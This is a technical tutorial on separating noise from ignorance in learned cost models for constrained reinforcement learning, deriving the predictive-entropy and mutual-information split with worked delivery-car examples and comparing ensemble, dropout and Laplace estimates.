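# Separating Noise from Ignorance in Learned Cost Models with Predictive Entropy and Mutual Information

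## Learned cost models and two kinds of uncertainty about cost

A learned cost model is a function fitted to data to predict how much harm an action will do, or how likely the action is to break a safety limit. Such models are used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a program that controls a car or a robot) improves its behaviour by trial and error. A model's predictions can be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance, so that even a perfect model could only give probabilities, or because the model had too little data to get those probabilities right. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* ("noise" for short) and the second *epistemic* ("ignorance"). More data reduces ignorance but not noise, so an agent that can tell them apart has better options.

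### Costs and limits

In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. A designer who worries about safety could subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but would then have to decide how many minutes of travel time a near miss is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two separate accounts. A cost function $c(s,a)$ assigns a number to the harm or danger of each action, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on the total:

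$$\text{maximise}_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ shrinks later amounts. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work.

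A delivery car, for example, might earn a higher reward the sooner it arrives, with a cost of 1 for each time step it spends too close to another vehicle and 0 for every other step. With $\gamma = 1$, the total cost of a trip is the number of unsafe steps, and a limit of $d = 0.01$ allows one unsafe step per hundred trips on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent under such a limit may still enter very costly states if it does so rarely enough. A stricter designer can require a safe distance at every step. Learning algorithms struggle to meet that requirement, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, and engineers often meet it with a separate filter that overrides unsafe actions.

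Many algorithms handle the limit by training the policy on $r - \lambda c$. They raise the weight $\lambda$ while the total cost is over the limit and lower it when the total cost is under. Whatever the algorithm, the policy's safety depends on the accuracy of $c$. If $c$ understates the danger of some rewarding manoeuvre, training will push the policy towards it.

### Where a cost model comes from

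Unlike a safe following distance, most of what makes driving dangerous is hard to write as a formula. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples. People disagree about what counts as unsafe, and a formula would have to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. In such cases the agent has to learn the cost, though the limit $d$ is often known.

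The most direct training data for a cost model are labels of "safe" or "unsafe". In Chirra and colleagues' scheme, software cuts a drive into segments, and an evaluator watches the drive and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Every state in the segment gets the segment's label, and a neural network learns to output the probability that a given action in a given state is safe. With enough data, this output approaches the share of safe segments among all segments in which the state and action occur. As a result, a harmless stretch of road just before a bad junction may count as dangerous. If it appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, it gets a 0.4 probability of being safe. Chirra and colleagues can rule out this error only for segments that are one step long.

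Labels can come from sensors instead of people. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) mounted switches on the front of a small radio-controlled car to record its collisions. Their network took a camera image and a planned sequence of controls and predicted the probability of a crash within the next few steps.

When nobody supplies labels, a cost model can learn from expert behaviour instead. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent computes the shortest path to the goal, finds that the expert took a detour, and infers that the squares the expert avoided are off limits. Cost models can also learn from comparisons between two options. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a cost model for a language model's answers on both human rankings of harmlessness and safe/unsafe labels.

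Sometimes the cost itself is no mystery and the agent is unsure only about what its actions will lead to. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, picture a car that must reach a goal without hitting any of the tyres in its way. The cost function is given; the way the car responds to its controls is not. They write the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t ,$$

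where $f$ is an unknown function and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. A learned $f$ combined with a known cost does the job of a cost model, since together they predict what an action will cost. The equation also gives noise and ignorance a symbol each, and the algorithm treats the two differently. It averages the cost over the disturbances $w_t$, but it draws a finite set of plausible candidates for $f$ and requires the policy to stay under the limit for every one of them.

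### From one model to many

If a cost model predicts a 0.5 probability of a violation for some action, we cannot tell from that number alone where the uncertainty comes from. A network can learn to output a variance with its prediction, but Kahn and colleagues warn that this variance reflects only the noise in the data. It is not guaranteed to be high on inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

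The usual remedy is to use many models instead of one. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the model's parameters $\theta$, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data to get the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \text{data})$. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes the posterior as capturing the set of plausible parameters given the data. The overall prediction is the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The plausible models give nearly the same probability where the data are sufficient to determine it and different probabilities elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions reflects ignorance.

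Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern neural network, so practitioners approximate it. A common method is an ensemble, a handful of networks with the same design that start from different random weights and train separately. Kahn and colleagues also gave each network its own training set, drawn at random, with replacement, from the full data. Networks trained this way tend to agree where data are dense and disagree where data are sparse. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only 5 on the real vehicles, which had to react in real time. They acknowledge that so few networks often give inaccurate estimates.

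A deeper problem than the small number of members is that training leaves them in different local optima, which are not distributed in proportion to the posterior. For that reason, *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) treats ensembles as a rough approximation of the posterior rather than a truly Bayesian method. Five networks with the same design and much the same data can also make the same errors, in which case their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

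### Entropy

Comparing uncertainties requires a scale, and the usual one is Shannon entropy. For a prediction that gives probability $p_i$ to outcome $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.325 nats, and a coin with two heads has none.

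These figures can be read as the best forecaster's average loss. Suppose a forecaster loses $-\ln q$ points after giving probability $q$ to the outcome that occurs. For the nine-in-ten coin, the best forecast is 0.9 for heads, which loses 0.105 points on heads and 2.303 on tails, or 0.325 on average. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, use this link between uncertainty and loss to argue that the decision at stake should determine the measure of uncertainty, so that variance is the right measure when the loss is squared error instead of logarithmic.

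Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, not how dangerous it is. Violation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy, so a safety system also needs the predicted cost.

### Two states with the same prediction

Suppose the delivery car has an ensemble of five cost models. Its route includes a crossing where, about half the time, pedestrians step out without looking. The car has thousands of recordings of the crossing, and each model gives a violation probability of 0.5. The route also includes a flooded underpass unlike anything in the training data, where the models give 0.02, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.98. The average is 0.5 in both places, so the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.693 nats in both. Only the individual predictions show that the uncertainty at the crossing is noise and that most of the uncertainty at the underpass is ignorance.

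At the crossing, another thousand recordings would leave the prediction at 0.5, so the car can only avoid the place or accept the risk, depending on its cost limit. One pass adds 0.5 to the expected cost, fifty times the limit of 0.01 per trip, so the car could use the crossing on at most one trip in fifty, even if the rest of its driving were flawless. At the underpass, more information would help. A person who looks at the camera image may be able to label it safe or unsafe straight away, which would move the prediction close to 0 or 1. If nobody is available, the car can stop and wait. Kahn and colleagues' robots instead slowed down when their models disagreed, so that a collision did little damage and still supplied a label.

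*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the contrast by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

They also report an objection that Bayesians often raise. An agent that must act at once, with no chance to refuse or ask, does not need to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since a probability of 0.5 implies the same expected cost whatever its source. This is correct for a single forced decision. It fails when the agent can decline, wait or query, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply, and it is also less secure when the agent acts repeatedly. Suppose the car goes through each place ten times and, for simplicity, the underpass is either always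 unsafe or never unsafe, with even odds. The expected number of violations is five in both places. But the chance that all ten passes go wrong is 1 in 1,024 at the crossing and 1 in 2 at the underpass, because a single unknown fact determines the outcome of all ten passes there. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warned engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who treats it as noise may overlook the dependence. Detecting this difference requires a limit on the worst cases, since the average cost is the same in both places.

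### From reliability engineering to deep learning

The terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" have a long history in the study of probability, and structural engineers used them well before they became common in machine learning. An engineer checking whether a beam will hold faces random loads and also imperfect knowledge of how those loads vary. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) work through a small case in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. A structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, both follow bell curves, and the structure fails if the load exceeds the strength. The probability of failure is then about 0.27 percent. But those averages are estimates, so the failure probability, which expresses the noise, is itself uncertain. If the true mean strength is 45, the same formula gives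 about 1 percent.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen proposed a pragmatic definition: uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The boundary so defined depends on the modelling set-up as much as on the world. The pedestrians at the crossing are noise to a car that registers only their positions, but a better camera that showed which way they were looking might make part of that noise learnable. Conversely, long feedback segments add noise to the labels of safe states. Uncertainty about cost is therefore irreducible only relative to the sensors and labelling method in use.

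Machine-learning researchers took up the distinction in the early 2010s, and Bickford Smith and colleagues date its popularity to the work of Yarin Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017. Kendall and Gal estimated both uncertainties with one deep network for images. They approximated a posterior over the network's weights to capture ignorance, and had the network output a noise level for each pixel. To check that the two quantities behaved as their names suggest, they trained a network to estimate distances in outdoor photographs, using a quarter, half and all of a dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78 as the training data grew, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they gave the fully trained network indoor photographs, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance did not rise.

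This became the standard picture of the two uncertainties, but Kendall and Gal's second experiment fits it less well. In that experiment, the network classified pixels in street scenes, a task closer to that of a cost model that separates safe from unsafe. The epistemic measure again rose on unfamiliar indoor images, by a factor of almost nine. But the aleatoric entropy, which should have stayed constant according to the standard picture, also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264. Bickford Smith and colleagues criticize the claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data as misleading. A network's noise estimate is itself learned from limited data, and it can be badly wrong where epistemic uncertainty is highest.

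## The identity that splits predictive entropy

The crossing and the underpass have the same average prediction, 0.5, and therefore the same entropy, 0.693 nats. To tell them apart, researchers compare the entropy of the average prediction with the average of the individual models' entropies. The first is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the usual measure of ignorance.

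### The derivation for a yes/no cost

Let the cost $y$ be 1 if an action causes a violation and 0 if it does not. In a given state, the model with parameters $\theta$ gives a violation probability $q_\theta$. The average over the posterior is $\bar p = \mathbb{E}_\theta[q_\theta]$, which for an ensemble is the plain mean over its members. For a yes/no outcome with probability $p$, the entropy formula becomes

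$$h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

so the predictive entropy, which measures the total uncertainty, is $h(\bar p)$. Since $\bar p$ is an average of the $q_\theta$, we can put that average in place of the two factors that stand in front of the logarithms:

$$h(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[-q_\theta \ln \bar p - (1-q_\theta)\ln(1-\bar p)\big].$$

The next step uses $-\ln \bar p = -\ln q_\theta + \ln (q_\theta/\bar p)$ and the matching equation for $1-\bar p$. Collecting terms gives

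$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[h(q_\theta)]}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[q_\theta \ln\frac{q_\theta}{\bar p} + (1-q_\theta)\ln\frac{1-q_\theta}{1-\bar p}\Big]}_{\text{ignorance}} .$$

The noise term is the expected conditional entropy, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which model was right. The ignorance term is the mutual information between the label $y$ and the parameters $\theta$. The derivation is exact and holds for any number of outcomes.

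The graph of $h$ shows why ignorance cannot be negative. It is an arch that rises from 0 at $p=0$ to 0.693 at $p=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $p=1$. If we mark each model's prediction on the arch, the average of these points lies below the arch unless they all coincide. Mutual information is the vertical distance from that average up to the arch. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) explain in *BatchBALD* that mutual information is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which can only happen if the models contradict each other.

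### Three states with four models each

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the delivery car now has four cost models. At the crossing, all four give 0.5. At the underpass, two give 0.02 and two give 0.98. The route also has a bridge, where three models give 0.05 and the fourth gives 0.45 because its training set happened to include a few recordings of black ice.

| State | Predictions | Average | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
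|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Underpass | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| Bridge | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.423 | 0.321 | 0.102 |

The first two rows are as expected, but the bridge result is more troubling. One model gives a violation probability nine times as high as the others, yet the bridge's ignorance score is about a sixth of the underpass's.

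If all four models had predicted 0.05, the total would have been 0.199 nats, all of it noise. The fourth model's prediction of 0.45 raises the total by 0.224. More than half of that increase (0.122) goes to the noise term, because 0.45 is close to even odds and the fourth model's own entropy is therefore 0.688, almost the maximum. If it had predicted 0.95 instead, ignorance would have been 0.390. A single differing prediction also adds less ignorance in a larger ensemble. With nine models at 0.05 and one at 0.45, ignorance falls to 0.055.

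A car that drives cautiously only when mutual information exceeds a threshold such as 0.2 nats would cross the bridge as if its models agreed. The average prediction is a better warning here because it triples from 0.05 to 0.15. A designer who wants a single high prediction to count for more has to use the highest prediction in the ensemble or another worst-case measure.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because the noise term is never negative. When the average violation probability is 0.01, predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, so mutual information can be no higher, however wrong the models are. Smith and Gal studied images altered to make a classifier confidently wrong, and that confidence alone keeps mutual information low. The same problem arises without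 an attacker when every member of an ensemble gives a dangerous road a violation probability of 0.01.

The crossing also needs a caveat, because "noise" can include differences that evaluators fail to notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers evaluators who compare two options, such as two answers from a language model, and are evenly divided between them. The options may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way the evaluators miss. In the extreme case where they notice nothing, the label is a fair coin with the full $\ln 2$ nats of entropy and no information about the difference between the options. A cost model trained on such labels would converge on 0.5 and all members would agree, so the split would count a hidden danger as noise. More labels from the same evaluators would not help, but giving them more time or a better view of what they are judging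 might.

### What one label is expected to teach

The name "mutual information" comes from a second reading of the ignorance term. By Bayes' rule, a label changes the posterior weight of a model by the same factor that separates the model's prediction from the average one:

$$\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)}{p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)} = \frac{p(\theta\mid x,y,\mathcal D)}{p(\theta\mid \mathcal D)} ,$$

where $x$ is the state and action and $\mathcal D$ is the data so far. The rule takes this form because an unlabelled $x$ carries no information about $\theta$. Now take the logarithm of both sides and average over $\theta$ and $y$ together. On the left, this gives the ignorance term derived above. On the right, it gives the entropy of the parameters before the label minus their expected entropy after it. So

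$$H[y\mid x,\mathcal D] - \mathbb{E}_\theta H[y\mid x,\theta] \;=\; H[\theta\mid\mathcal D] - \mathbb{E}_y H[\theta\mid x,y,\mathcal D] .$$

We can check this at the underpass. Four equally plausible models have an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats. Whichever label we observe, two of the models end up with a weight of 0.49 each and the other two with 0.01 each, so the entropy falls to 0.791 nats. The drop is 0.595 nats, which matches the table.

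At the bridge, the label is "safe" with probability 0.85, and that label would lower the parameter entropy by only 0.023 nats. The label is "unsafe" with probability 0.15, and that label would raise the fourth model's weight from 0.25 to 0.75 and lower the entropy by 0.549 nats. The weighted average is 0.102 nats. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) describes the score as the information gain from each possible label, weighted by the current belief in that label. This weighting partly explains the bridge's low score, because an "unsafe" label would be very informative but three of the car's four models assign it a very low probability.

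The right-hand side of the equation is much older than deep learning. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) defined the value of an experiment as the information it is expected to give about unknown parameters, and used this measure to design experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. Statisticians came to call it Lindley's measure (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*). MacKay (1992) applied the idea to selecting training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He wrote that a distinctive feature of Lindley's approach is that the choice of experiment does not depend on any later test or loss function.

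The right-hand side is impractical to compute directly for a modern model. The model may have millions of parameters, and nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of a distribution over that many dimensions. The posterior also has to be recomputed for every candidate input and every possible label, which means 20,000 updates for 10,000 unlabelled recordings and two labels. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoided both problems by computing the left-hand side instead. It needs only the current posterior, and for a yes/no label every entropy in it is a value of $h$. Their rule, "Bayesian active learning by disagreement" (BALD), is to label the input on which the plausible models disagree most.

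They also explained why the subtraction matters. Maximum entropy sampling, an older rule, picks the input with the highest predictive entropy. This works if noise is the same everywhere, because the second term is then constant. In classification the noise varies, and the older rule keeps picking inputs near the decision boundary or in noisy regions. The car would keep sending its evaluators recordings of the crossing, all with a BALD score of zero.

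*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) defines epistemic uncertainty as total entropy minus expected conditional entropy. It then shows that MacKay's objective, the expected drop in parameter entropy, leads to the same quantity, so the score for choosing which points to label also measures epistemic uncertainty.

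This is convenient, but BALD gives equal credit for information about anything in the model. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) splits the score into information relevant to the predictions under evaluation and information about other differences between the candidate models, and only the first justifies requesting a label. BALD can also favor the less useful label when there is a cost limit. Suppose the car may accept a violation probability of at most 0.01. On one road, half the models predict 0.6 and half predict 0.9; on another, half predict 0.002 and half predict 0.05. Mutual information is 0.063 nats on the first road and 0.014 on the second, so BALD would label the first. But the car has to avoid the first road whichever models are right, so only a label on the second could change what it does.

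### Ignorance as expected regret

In the derivation, the ignorance term appeared as an average of

$$D(q_\theta\,\|\,\bar p) = q_\theta \ln\frac{q_\theta}{\bar p} + (1-q_\theta)\ln\frac{1-q_\theta}{1-\bar p} .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So mutual information is the average divergence of each model's prediction from the mean prediction. At the bridge, the divergence is 0.255 for the model that gives 0.45 and 0.051 for each of the others, which averages to 0.102.

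The KL divergence also measures regret under the logarithmic loss introduced earlier. If the true violation probability is $q$ and a forecaster announces $\bar p$, the forecaster's expected loss is $-q\ln\bar p-(1-q)\ln(1-\bar p)$. With knowledge of $q$, the expected loss would be $h(q)$. The difference is the forecaster's regret, and it equals $D(q\,\|\,\bar p)$. Averaging this regret over the plausible values of $q$ gives the mutual information, so the car's expected loss per forecast at the bridge is 0.102 nats higher than it would be if the correct model were known.

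Announcing $\bar p$ gives the car the lowest expected regret. Announcing any other probability $r$ raises it by $D(\bar p\,\|\,r)$. For instance, if the car announced the majority's forecast at the bridge, 0.05, its expected regret would rise from 0.102 to 0.172.

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, generalized this to any loss function. They define the minimum excess risk as the smallest expected loss a learner can reach with the data it has, minus the smallest it could reach if it knew the true parameters. They identify this difference with epistemic uncertainty, and the loss that remains when the parameters are known with aleatoric uncertainty. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) explains that under logarithmic loss these two quantities are the mutual information and the conditional entropy. The excess risk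 then shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln N)/N$ for $N$ training examples, while the conditional entropy stays constant. More data therefore reduces ignorance but not noise, although this holds only on average over possible datasets and inputs.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) distinguish this expected regret from the regret that a model actually incurs, and benchmark uncertainty estimates by how well they identify the latter. Expected regret is an average over the models in the posterior, so it is reliable only if one of them is roughly right. If black ice raises the true probability of a violation on the bridge to 0.99, the regret of announcing 0.15 is 1.82 nats, about 18 times the expected figure. MacKay conceded in the abstract of the 1992 paper that criteria of this kind assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this might be their main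 weakness. It probably is for a safety system, because the accidents that matter most tend to be those to which none of the models gave much probability.

### The same split with variances

Variance offers a second way to make the division. The law of total variance states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]) ,$$

which for a yes/no cost becomes

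$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[q_\theta(1-q_\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta) .$$

Under squared loss, noise is again an average over the single models, and ignorance is the variance of their predictions, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses for each class of a classifier. Ignorance is 0 out of a total of 0.250 at the crossing, 0.230 out of 0.250 at the underpass, and 0.030 out of 0.128 at the bridge. It can still be read as average regret, because a forecaster who announces $\bar p$ when the truth is $q$ has a regret of $(q-\bar p)^2$, and averaging this over the models gives the variance.

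When the models nearly agree, a simple formula connects the two measures. The curvature of $h$ at $\bar p$ is $-1/(\bar p(1-\bar p))$, so expanding $h(q_\theta)$ to second order around $\bar p$ and averaging gives

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta)}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} .$$

Two equally plausible models at 0.13 and 0.17 have a mutual information of 0.00157 nats by both the exact formula and the approximation. The approximation is less accurate when the models disagree more. It gives 0.118 at the bridge, where the exact value is 0.102, and 0.461 at the underpass, where the exact value is 0.595. The approximation is related to Pearson's chi-square statistic. *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic* (2026) derives the corresponding result for tables of counts.

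Xing derives the same formula by analyzing inattentive evaluators. In that analysis, the probability of a label is a logistic function of the true difference between two options multiplied by an attention factor $\beta$. For small $\beta$, the information in a label is proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving the evaluators' attention leaves a quarter of the information per label.

Smith and Gal used a cruder expansion, which replaces $-\ln p$ with $1-p$ throughout. Mutual information then becomes the sum of the variances over all classes, a result that *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates. For a yes/no cost, the sum is $2\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta)$. They suggested that this explains why the variance of a network's outputs, previously a rather ad hoc score, worked about as well as mutual information in practice. The approximation matches the second-order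 formula exactly at $\bar p = 0.5$. But a well-behaved safety system spends most of its time where violations are rare, and at $\bar p = 0.01$ the correct factor in front of the variance is about 50, not 2.

That factor also makes variance and mutual information rank states differently. Suppose half the models give 0.01 and half give 0.09 in one state, while half give 0.46 and half give 0.54 in another. Both states have a variance of 0.0016, but mutual information is 0.019 nats in the first and 0.003 in the second. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes this difference geometrically, with variance belonging to a flat geometry, where shifting all predictions equally leaves their spread unchanged, and entropy to a curved one. If we widen the second pair to 0.45 and 0.55, the two measures rank the states in opposite orders. The second state's variance rises to 0.0025, above the first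 state's, but its mutual information is still lower, at 0.005 nats.

In a yes/no problem, entropy gives more weight than variance to disagreement about rare violations. Which measure is better depends on how the car will use it. If the car adds up expected violations over many trips, an error of 0.05 in a probability is worse than an error of 0.04 wherever it occurs, so variance is the natural choice. If the car needs to check whether a road that looks nearly safe really is, the difference between 1 in 100 and 9 in 100 deserves the extra weight that entropy gives it. There is also a separate debate about which axioms an uncertainty measure should satisfy. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) finds the entropy measures incoherent in several respects, and variance avoids at least one of the axiom violations.

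### Costs on a continuous scale

Many costs are amounts, such as euros of damage. Suppose each model predicts a bell curve with its own mean and a shared noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the means themselves follow a bell curve with variance $s^2$ across the posterior. The averaged prediction is then a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2+s^2$. A Gaussian with variance $v$ has an entropy of $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$, so

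$$\text{mutual information} = \tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\Big) ,$$

while the variance split simply reports $s^2$ as ignorance and $\sigma^2$ as noise. Entropy therefore measures ignorance relative to noise, and variance measures it in squared units of cost. If we restate the damage in cents, the variance grows by a factor of 10,000 and the mutual information does not change. The total and noise entropies do change, and either can even be negative, so for continuous costs only their difference has a clear meaning.

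The two measures can therefore differ in a second way. Suppose that on a paved road the damage has a noise standard deviation of €1 and the models' means have a standard deviation of €1, while on a gravel road the figures are €10 and €3. Measured by variance, ignorance about the gravel road is nine times as large. Measured by entropy, ignorance is larger for the paved road, at 0.347 nats against 0.043. One measurement on the paved road would halve the variance of the models' means, from 1 to 0.5. On the gravel road, where the noise is much larger than the spread of the means, one measurement would reduce the variance by only about 8 percent, but this is a larger absolute drop, from 9 to 8.26. A designer who wants the largest absolute reduction in squared error should still measure the gravel road first.

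If noise is the same everywhere, the disagreement disappears, because mutual information then rises and falls with $s^2$. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (Riis, Antunes and colleagues, 2022) shows this for the Gaussian process, a model that gives a bell-curve prediction at every input. With one fixed noise level, BALD chooses the same inputs as plain predictive entropy, but not when the noise level and the smoothness of the function are themselves uncertain. For yes/no costs, predictive entropy can never stand in for mutual information this way, because the noise depends on the violation probability.

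Each member of an ensemble of neural networks usually predicts its own mean and variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the mean of the members' variances as the noise and the variance of their means as the ignorance. Computing this split takes only simple arithmetic, whereas the entropy of an average of several bell curves has no closed formula and has to be estimated. That convenience probably explains much of the variance split's popularity in regression.

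The variance split can miss important disagreements, though. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) compares the two splits and warns that the variance term is an incomplete summary when models differ in more than their means. For example, suppose one model of a manoeuvre predicts exactly €5 of damage every time, while another, equally plausible, predicts either nothing or €10 with even odds. Both means are €5, so the variance split attributes none of the variance to ignorance and all 12.5 of it to noise. Mutual information is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two models, because a single trial would reveal which is right. If the car may never cause more than €8 of damage, that trial would also settle whether the manoeuvre is allowed.

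## Computing the split from many trained models

The formulas for noise and ignorance average over every plausible model. In practice, a handful of trained models has to represent them all, and for a yes/no cost the calculation is short:

1. Train $M$ cost models on the same task, with some source of variation between them.
2. For the state and action in question, collect the models' violation probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_M$.
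3. Average them to get $\hat p$.
4. Compute $h(\hat p)$, the total uncertainty.
5. Compute $h(q_m)$ for each model and average the results, which gives the noise.
6. Subtract the noise from the total, which gives the ignorance.

Steps 2 to 6 take a few lines of code. Step 1 takes a lot of computation and determines how to interpret the result. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, follow this recipe, giving every training example a new random weight for each model. They prove that the ratio of the result to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Like MacKay's criteria, the proof assumes that one of the candidate models is correct. It also assumes that the data can identify that model's parameters. Jain and Bates admit that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

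### Where the models come from

The most popular source of these models is the deep ensemble, whose networks are trained on the same data and differ only in the random seed. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Disagreement among the networks therefore doesn't measure how much they would have changed if trained on a different random sample of data.

Jain and Bates measured both parts by training a separate deep ensemble on each of several reweighted copies of the data. On four classification tasks, the part due to the data was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times the part due to the seeds. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 83 to 94 percent of the seed part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. Together, these figures imply that an ordinary ensemble captures very roughly 55 to 80 percent of the full estimate. The lowest share comes from a skin-lesion task with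 900 training images, and a cost model trained on a few hundred accidents is probably closer to that case than to the large image datasets. Training each network on its own resampled dataset, as Kahn and colleagues did with their robots, restores the missing part.

The seed part is also an odd kind of ignorance, because averaging more networks reduces it without new labels. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a problem this causes. Suppose half of all trained networks give the flooded underpass a violation probability of 0.02 and half give it 0.98. If each member of the ensemble is itself the average of a hundred networks, every member predicts about 0.5. The members then agree, so their predictions no longer distinguish the underpass from the crossing. Disagreement between random forests likewise shrinks as each forest gets more trees.

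Dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step, avoids training several networks. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe how one network can produce many slightly different predictions if dropout is left on at prediction time. Each pass uses a different random subset of units. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), this method approximates the posterior crudely, often underestimates ignorance, and needs many passes.

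The dropout rate is harder to choose than the number of passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes for yes/no classifiers and found no significant difference with 50 or 500. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) varied the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.6 and warned that too low a rate may understate the uncertainty, while too high a rate harms the predictions. More passes cannot correct a bad rate, because they only give a more precise estimate of the disagreement that rate produces. For ensembles, the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) suggests trying several settings, checking how reliable the resulting uncertainties are, and keeping the best setting. This pragmatic rule would work for the dropout rate too.

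The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It treats the posterior as a bell curve centred on the trained weights, wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss and narrow where it affects the loss a lot. We can draw any number of models from this curve without further training, but they all lie near one solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different ones.

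Depeweg and colleagues used a fourth source, a Bayesian neural network with latent noise inputs. It predicts

$$y = f(x, z; W) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $W$ are the network's weights, $\varepsilon$ is ordinary bell-curve noise, and $z$ is a random number that the network receives as an extra input and can turn into noise of almost any shape. A manoeuvre that costs either nothing or €10 is no problem for such a network, because it can learn to map low values of $z$ to one outcome and high values to the other. Redrawing $z$ and $\varepsilon$ with $W$ fixed produces noise, and redrawing $W$ produces ignorance.

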